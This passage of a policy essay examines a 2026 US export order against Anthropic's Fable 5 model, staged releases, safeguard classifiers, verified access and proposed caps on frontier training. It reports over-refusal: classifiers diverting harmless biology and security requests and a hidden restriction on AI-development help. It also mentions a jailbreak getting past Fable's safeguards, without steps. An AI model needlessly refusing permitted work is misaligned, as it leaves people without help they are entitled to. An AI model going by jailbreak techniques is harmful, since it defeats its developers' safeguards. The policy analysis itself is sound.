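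Foreign customers began looking for data centres and suppliers in Europe, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "European internet". The Obama administration declassified documents, added safeguards for foreigners and opened talks with allies. According to Kerry, the distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. He thinks the order against Anthropic repeated the mistake because it "brands allies as adversaries".

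The comparison with the Snowden disclosures is good evidence of diplomatic harm. In both cases Washington treated Americans differently from everyone else, and the resentment that followed in 2013 outlasted the policy changes meant to ease it. The comparison is weaker evidence that American companies will lose their markets. Kerry himself describes Europe as still trying to end its dependence on American technology thirteen years after Snowden. European customers had reasons to leave, but most evidently found the alternatives worse.

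AI customers may act faster than customers did in 2013. The June order stopped service, which surveillance had not done, so a bank or hospital has a practical reason to keep a second model ready. Open-weight models also make that easier than replacing a search engine or a large cloud company was then. But a customer who wants the best model will still usually have to buy it from an American company.

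### The other verdicts

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Kerry that foreign governments have learned a lasting lesson. He compares American control of AI models with China's control of magnets and Iran's of the Strait of Hormuz. He argues that foreign companies must choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models that are slightly behind. Some countries, he says, may choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom" even if this leaves them with worse AI.

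He differs from Kerry in treating this partly as something a government might have to accept. He thinks the debate over AI safety is no longer abstract and that sharing the most powerful models with allies carries its own risks. He mainly objects that the United States has no comprehensive law for such decisions, so officials improvise with export controls. A country without such a law could suffer cyberattacks as well as slower growth.

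R Street objects more to how the government used its power. It notes that other models could do what Fable had done, but the government restricted only a company it had already fallen out with. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, though officials denied one. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, which suggests their concern went beyond one company.

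Graylin and Rosenwasser contrast a commercial AI model with enriched uranium, which they say a government can physically contain "with no consequences". Uranium controls did have consequences, as Schmidt and Fukuda made clear in 1977, but the contrast is right about who bears them. Carter's policy angered governments and nuclear companies, while the June order interrupted the work of individual users worldwide on the day Anthropic received it.

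The German Marshall Fund is less worried about the damage. It considers full technological independence for Europe unachievable and impractical. It expects European governments to move national security data onto home-grown systems while ordinary businesses keep using American ones. It recommends a transatlantic forum where officials could settle such disputes before they disrupt access. Existing export control groups work by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI.

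The order's defenders included David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation. He said that the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic could easily resolve the matter by fixing it. On his account, the order was a temporary measure aimed at a single fault, which is much easier to defend than a permanent ban on foreign users.

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, gives the best general argument for acting early, though he does not endorse the order. He says a government can judge a model by its incremental risk, meaning what it lets an adversary do beyond what other tools already allow, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence was about incremental risk, and if its tests were sound, the order achieved almost nothing by that standard. But a government that waits for proof of a new danger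 may act too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

That argument is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. Anthropic could shut Fable down at any time, and did. The danger was harder to reverse only if an attacker used the model before the shutdown or a rival copied its abilities by training another model on its answers.

The timing also helps the government's case, because a shutdown disrupts users least just after a release, when they remember how to work without the model and the previous one is still running. If officials had spent six months establishing how serious the jailbreak was, they would have known much more, but by then many businesses would have depended on Fable. Hoefer, however, sees a risk that officials will gradually restrict far more than they need to, because it is easier to show that a capability exists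 than to compare it with every rival model.

### What ended the order

In his official letters, Lutnick attributed the reversal to better security. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", that appropriate safeguards were in place, and that the company would cooperate on standards for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls, announcing that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In reports of the letters, he does not mention customers, lost revenue or complaints from allies.

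Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, likewise report that easing officials' concern about people getting round the safeguards mattered most. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It adds that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

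That last detail makes the official explanation harder to accept in full. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong and every model tested could reproduce Fable's demonstration, the new classifier reduced the danger very little and may have mattered mainly because the government could cite it as a fix. If instead the jailbreak had exposed Mythos's full abilities, as Fox Business reported, the classifier closed a serious gap, which is enough to explain the reversal.

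The silence about civilian costs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lutnick had imposed the controls on the ground that the models might reach foreign military intelligence, so he had to withdraw them on the same ground. He could hardly have cited customer complaints as the reason for lifting them while saying that the danger remained.

Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, added pressure to finish quickly in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They pointed out that businesses, researchers and public agencies relied on advanced AI for work ranging from health care to national defence. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade it to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day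 Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, though nothing shows that their deadline prompted him.

Sacks had said on 13 June that the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as possible. Officials therefore seem to have intended a short interruption even before the open letter, the lawsuit and most of the foreign criticism. Most likely, they wanted a quick settlement because civilian use was so broad, and the new safeguards gave them terms on which to settle. The case is weak evidence that civilian losses forced the government to retreat. It also does not show how long the government could have kept Fable offline if Anthropic had been unable to satisfy it.

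As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials and developers could use the scale to discuss Hoefer's incremental risk before a shutdown.

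Lutnick gave up less, because in the letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. The withdrawal four days later left Legion LegalTech's lawsuit with no restriction to overturn, much as the relaxed encryption rules of 2000 had removed restrictions that Bernstein was challenging.

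## Restricting a capability or a user group instead of a whole model

The order of 12 June took two models away from everyone because officials feared that a few people might misuse one capability, finding and exploiting software flaws. AI developers were already trying narrower restrictions. They gave some new models to chosen partners first, and released others to the public but blocked requests on dangerous subjects. Most people could still use the public models for nearly everything they used AI for. The refusals mainly hindered security specialists and biologists, whose legitimate work closely resembles the misuse that developers want to prevent.

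### Chosen partners first

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

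Anthropic wanted its partners to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The encryption controls of the 1990s had also provided time, but intelligence agencies used it to adjust to a loss. Glasswing's partners could use the time to make widely used software safer, which stood to benefit people who never had access to Mythos Preview. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

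Everyone else still had Anthropic's older models. On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing, but wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

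OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was shorter, lasting 13 days. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the new series to a small group of partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a wide release, and the public got the models on 9 July. Until then, other customers still had GPT-5.5.

OpenAI held back all three versions of GPT-5.6, though their abilities differed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle version, Terra, as roughly equal to GPT-5.5 at half the price, so most customers who had to wait for Terra lost only a discount. Even the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the level of cyber ability OpenAI calls "Critical". In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI admitted that such tests cannot cover every way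 people might use a model, which justifies some caution but is a weak reason to withhold the cheaper versions too.

### Public release with some requests diverted

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it used classifiers to check each request for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

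Diverting some sessions to another model costs users much less than a shutdown. The June order sent 20 million users back to Opus 4.8, which cost them $8 million a day by the earlier rough estimate. If only 5 per cent of their sessions had gone back to it, they would have lost about $400,000 a day.

That calculation unrealistically spreads the loss evenly across users. Suppose 5 per cent of users were biologists or security specialists, and the classifiers diverted 80 per cent of their sessions and nobody else's. The average would be only 4 per cent, but those specialists would have lost most of what was new in Fable. Anthropic's average also includes correctly diverted requests, so it does not measure mistakes.

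Anthropic deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People who asked about a blood test or a biology lesson got an older model until 7 August, when Anthropic narrowed the restriction. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and the company conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

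The company also restricted help with developing advanced AI models, at first without showing users when the restriction applied. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction harms users more than a visible one, because users who do not know that an answer has been made worse have no reason to try another model.

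When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave users access in stages and blocked some requests. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines as being able to find and develop ways to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The first users were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

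Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that those customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but not to create exploits. OpenAI kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI expected to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak.

| Release in 2026 | What ordinary users kept | Who was left out | How long |
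|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Older Claude models | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 gave the public a restricted version of a similar model |
| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | GPT-5.5 | Everyone except selected partners | 13 days |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | Fable for most work, Opus for flagged requests | Biologists and security specialists, for much of their work | About two months for everyday biology questions; still in place for drug development and exploits in September |
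| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Astra, including defensive security work | Security specialists who needed its full cyber functions | No end date at launch |

### One skill, two uses

The dangerous part of an AI model is hard to separate from the rest, whereas a supplier can sell a reactor without an enrichment plant. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so removing that ability would probably make the model a worse programmer. Developers leave the ability in the model and try to control when people can use it. They can do this only while users reach the model through the developer's computers, because anyone who could download Fable could run it without the classifiers.

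Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It intends to allow harmless work, such as debugging or installing security updates. The two categories in between are low-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and high-risk tasks, such as developing exploits or penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems.

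A hired tester and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier cannot reliably determine from the request. The company therefore blocks high-risk work for the general public. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", because a classifier that allowed every request that was probably harmless would miss more attacks.

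Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Similarly, making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against.

For Fable 5, Anthropic also tried to block searches for flaws that no other widely available model could find. This applies Hoefer's idea of incremental risk to single requests, and it makes sense as security policy. But those are also the flaws for which defenders most need the newest model, so the restriction removed much of the value Fable added to their work, although they kept the help that older models could already give.

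On 1 September Anthropic began letting customers use its updated model to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is a clearer separation, though knowing about a flaw still helps an attacker. Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports of flaws or by studying the fixes.

### How often the safeguards are wrong

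Anthropic said that its August update reduced biology diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. If the new boundary is right, about 85 per cent of the biology requests it had previously diverted did not need diverting. However, when the company repeated the figure in September, it was referring only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is correct, the overall share of mistaken diversions could have been lower.

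Anthropic also reported about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session among programmers using Fable 5.1. Part of that fall came from the decision to allow searches for flaws, not from more accurate classifiers. The earlier rate was probably high because Anthropic had added a stricter classifier after the June order.

A coding test gives some idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent, so Fable completed about a twelfth fewer tasks. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the test may contain more security work than an ordinary programmer does. Opus 5 scored 52.3 per cent, so programmers were still better off with the restricted model than with the next best one.

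These measurements all come from the company that runs the safeguards, and the safeguards make independent checks harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus. The problem appears to have been widespread. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

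Malware analysis shows how hard it is to make classifiers precise. After Fable returned in July, Anthropic listed malware analysis, which means taking malware apart to see how it works, among the harmless activities it did not intend to block. But in October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the company's classifiers might interrupt such work. According to Anthropic, the classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a programmer can trigger a diversion with text that somebody else wrote.

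The restrictions have spread to more models. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 send requests for exploits and penetration testing to Opus 4.8. As cheaper models become more capable, developers have to restrict them too, so specialists cannot count on avoiding the safeguards by choosing a less powerful model.

### Checking the user

Since the same request can be legitimate or criminal, developers have begun to verify who is asking. On 6 October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and show that they protect their accounts. The company aims to reply or ask for more information within seven business days, whereas one firm waited a year for permission to use its own encryption software abroad.

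Independent researchers, including those who search for flaws to collect rewards from companies, can get only the first level unless an approved organisation employs them. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. It can withdraw permission later, so a security company that depends on the program could still lose its tools.

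A developer can also give customers the results of a dangerous capability without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. This method suits a hospital that wants safer software better than a researcher who needs to try something the product does not offer.

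Biologists have waited longer than security specialists for verified access. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme by 1 September, almost three months after Fable's release. Researchers can now apply to use a later model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme should reduce their losses, but a small laboratory will find the applications and security rules harder to manage than a drug company will.

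### Allies and approved lists

Lists of permitted users spare the public but can offend excluded governments, because they show whom the supplier trusts. Even before the June order, foreign diplomats told Kerry they were frustrated that Project Glasswing had begun with only American participants. Anthropic extended the project to more than 15 countries after eight weeks. Allied governments also had some part in Fable's release, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards.

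The delay did limited harm because when an American company repairs its software, its foreign customers are protected too. But European companies with their own software had to wait to examine it with the best tool. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again started with American organisations, and said it was coordinating with the US government to admit foreign partners. The European Commission's July plan for cybersecurity and AI calls for structured ways to get secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund. That would give European defenders more dependable access than they get by relying on an American company to select them.

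OpenAI raised a different objection during the GPT-5.6 preview. It wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from customers, defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process. About the government's role, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web (2026), that officials approved access customer by customer, which would have given them a veto.

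OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, and it was not against all lists, since it chooses the members of Daybreak itself. But its concern about lasting government involvement was reasonable. By October, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing every new organisation that applied for Anthropic's highest level of cyber access. Officials no longer decided who could use a new model at all, as they reportedly had with GPT-5.6, but they still had a say in who could use its most powerful cyber functions.

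## Proposals to limit frontier training worldwide

Staged releases and classifiers control who can use a model after its developer has trained it. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop anyone from training much more capable models in the first place. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Horowitz and Kahn allowed that superintelligence might be an exception to their case against nuclear-style controls. A ban on training would deny everyone the benefits of such models, so the lost use could be far larger than in any of the earlier cases. The loss is also harder to estimate, because nobody has used these models.

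### Three proposals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the least restrictive proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want states to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, while using AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. According to Hatz, their measures include securing chips and model weights and adding technical safeguards against misuse. Commercial use and development would continue. They rely on deterrence between states. If one state tried to dominate the rest through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The civilian cost would normally be small, but an attack on a data centre could also cut off the centre's commercial customers.

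*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on models started at 10²⁶, a hundred times the level of the proposed ban. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would prevent anyone from training either of them again in the same way.

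Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility and accept inspectors. A small laboratory could still keep its own machines. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because a limit on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The training limit alone would delay such a model by about four years, and a longer delay would depend mostly on the research ban. Scher and colleagues hope to keep that ban narrow, since they think at most tens of thousands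 of people have the skills to do the work.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes the third proposal. He earlier helped draft a moratorium on dangerous AI development, published as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that export controls like the June order against Anthropic are far too weak for the danger. Members of his treaty would ban superintelligence at home, check on one another, and use export controls and sanctions against outsiders who tried to build it. He does not say where the treaty would set the limit on training. A limit just above today's best models would deprive civilians of much more than one set far above them.

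| | What people could still use | What the proposal would delay | What participating states would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Commercial AI, including new models | Rogue actors' access to dangerous AI, and any one state's bid for dominance | Economic and military gains from their own AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing models, small new ones, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars | More capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades | Security, and access to chips and data centres that non-members could not have |
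| Miotti | Not specified | Superintelligence, with no end date | Protection from superintelligence |

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement, but some politicians support a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

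### What users would keep

AI's wide civilian use is a weaker objection to a cap on training than it was to the June order, because the proposal by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. Users would lose only the improvements that newer models would have brought.

That difference would start small but grow every year. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year's new models would have been worth another 10 cents a day to a user. A one-year halt would cost the user $36.50. By the tenth year, the loss would be $1 a day, and the ten-year total would be about $2,000, or 55 times the first year's loss. An argument that works well for a short pause is therefore much weaker for one that lasts decades.

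It also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues warned in late 2025 that if developers had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. They treat this risk as a reason to act early. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for hacking. This falls well short of the catastrophe they have in mind, but it makes the assumption harder to rely on.

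They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing AI capabilities, harming industry and financial markets, and losing America's technological lead. They argue that a large enough danger justifies large sacrifices, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that governments impose strict precautions against far smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents. But those precautions do not usually require giving up the technology, so the comparison does not establish how much benefit would justify accepting a 10 per cent risk.

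### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to work that out. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a utility function, a formula for how well off a person is at a given level of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person, and ū is a constant that makes being alive worth more than being dead, with death counted as zero. γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. If a person's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra dollar falls to half its previous level when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

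In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a chance of killing everyone. Jones tries 1 per cent and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up". Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life,

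with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, so Jones uses a ratio of 6. At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. At 2 per cent the loss is 12 per cent, so people should not use the AI at all. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year, whatever γ is.

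If the risk is 1 per cent, when to stop developing AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, so they are less willing to accept the same risk. They should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10 times their annual consumption.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
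|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility today is therefore 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Few people would risk much for a gain of one sixth.

Jones's second model treats the decision as a single gamble and compares it with a future without advanced AI, in which consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year. It also allows for AI improving medicine. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

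| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Ordinary growth plays the same role here as the substitute model in the June case. With γ at 2, people with no other prospect of growth should accept a one-in-seven risk in exchange for infinite consumption. But people can expect 2 per cent growth anyway, which halves the risk they should accept.

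Medical progress affects how much risk is worth accepting much more than growth does. Halving the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In Jones's model, extra consumption loses value as people get richer but extra years of life do not, so people should accept a much larger risk to get them. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, as Scher and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, and γ is 2, faster growth alone does not justify the gamble, but faster growth with a halved death rate easily does.

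The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on whether the medical gains need the banned models. Scher and colleagues would still allow specialised AI for safe purposes, and Jones mentions existing systems that help with protein folding and drug discovery. If such systems could deliver most of the medical progress, a ban would mainly delay growth, and it would be the better choice in the model at a 10 per cent risk. Nuclear controls are bearable because peaceful uses can be separated from dangerous ones, and the same separation would matter for AI. But nobody knows how much medicine would advance with specialised systems alone.

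Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too.

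Jones counts extinction only as the sum of everyone's deaths. Many people think it would be worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which proponents of a halt want. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

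### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote early about the dangers of superintelligence, argues against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a slower death. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. In his account, a delay most harms the old and the sick, who may not live to see it end.

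He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfied (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x would have to be below 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

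Hardly anyone proposes to launch superintelligence tomorrow or never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, there is no reason to wait. The table applies the formula to two rates of progress.

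| Risk at the start | Best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if it falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

At a starting risk of 10 per cent, slow research lowers the risk by only one percentage point in the first year, while about 2.5 per cent of people die waiting. At 50 per cent, the same research lowers it by five points, so waiting is worthwhile. Bostrom finds that the justified delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or value additional centuries of life less than the years they already expect, though it seldom reaches decades. It would be much longer if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence.

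In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore favours developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release. A cap at 10²⁴ operations would instead stop development early, and researchers would have to study the danger without the system that causes it. Scher and colleagues would reply that a dangerous system may not stay under control while people test it. If they are right, the rapid safety progress Bostrom expects would come too late.

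Bostrom's result also depends on counting only people who are alive now. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he would not argue for this as the correct view. Including future generations could make much longer delays worthwhile, because extinction would prevent those people from living. Even so, his paper is a reason to doubt that a halt would be harmless. If superintelligence could extend life that much, decades of delay would deprive billions of people of most of the life they might have had.

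He doubts that governments would carry out a pause well. A strictly enforced international ban might never end, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere and show that it was safe. A loosely enforced one would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He sees more promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

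### Paying countries to stay in

Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" offered civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint, and some writers want to do the same with AI. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher described civilian nuclear power as a sort of compensation to countries that gave up the bomb. Hatz's review covers two similar schemes. "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny key inputs to outsiders. "NPT+" would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and benefit sharing.

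The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would deny non-members any AI chips that might help to build superintelligence if left unsupervised. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because chips and models are useful to almost every business and hospital, whereas a reactor only supplies electricity. But if a government refused, its civilians would suffer for it. Members would also depend on the two leading powers for permission to use their chips, much as Brazil feared depending on American uranium.

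A more basic difference from nuclear trade is that a country that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear electricity, while a ban would deny everyone the cures and growth that superintelligence might bring. The members could share existing AI, and compensation could make up for unequal access to it, but not for the loss of those future gains.

The larger those gains look, the more a government might be tempted to cheat. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building something that could destroy it. That is convincing if every government believes the danger is high, but a government that put the risk at 2 per cent could reach a different conclusion, especially if it expected to keep most of the gains. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) supports this worry, finding that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

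Poorer countries may be more tempted than rich ones to leave a worldwide ban, because extra consumption is worth more to people who have little. With γ at 2, Jones's simpler model puts the break-even risk at about 1.7 per cent a year for Americans and 4 per cent for people who consume half as much. Poorer countries would therefore give up more under a ban, and the proposals that offer them compensation are more likely to keep them in.

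Scher and colleagues propose deterring cheating with inspections and sanctions and, if those fail, disrupting the offending project by other means. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would catch up within a couple of years, so their agreement has to hold almost everywhere.

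The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot fully explain this, because it did not exist for more than twenty of those years. According to a study Hatz reports, the treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and had a common interest in stopping the bomb from spreading. Its researchers think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. They also explain that the Soviet Union had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid part of that problem, since the United States would give up its lead, but other countries might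 resent the special powers it would give the United States and China.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy partly as a source of such warnings, but she cautions that history cannot show what would have happened under different policies. Scher and colleagues are similarly careful, saying that their own precedents show that governments can adopt such measures but not that the measures would work.
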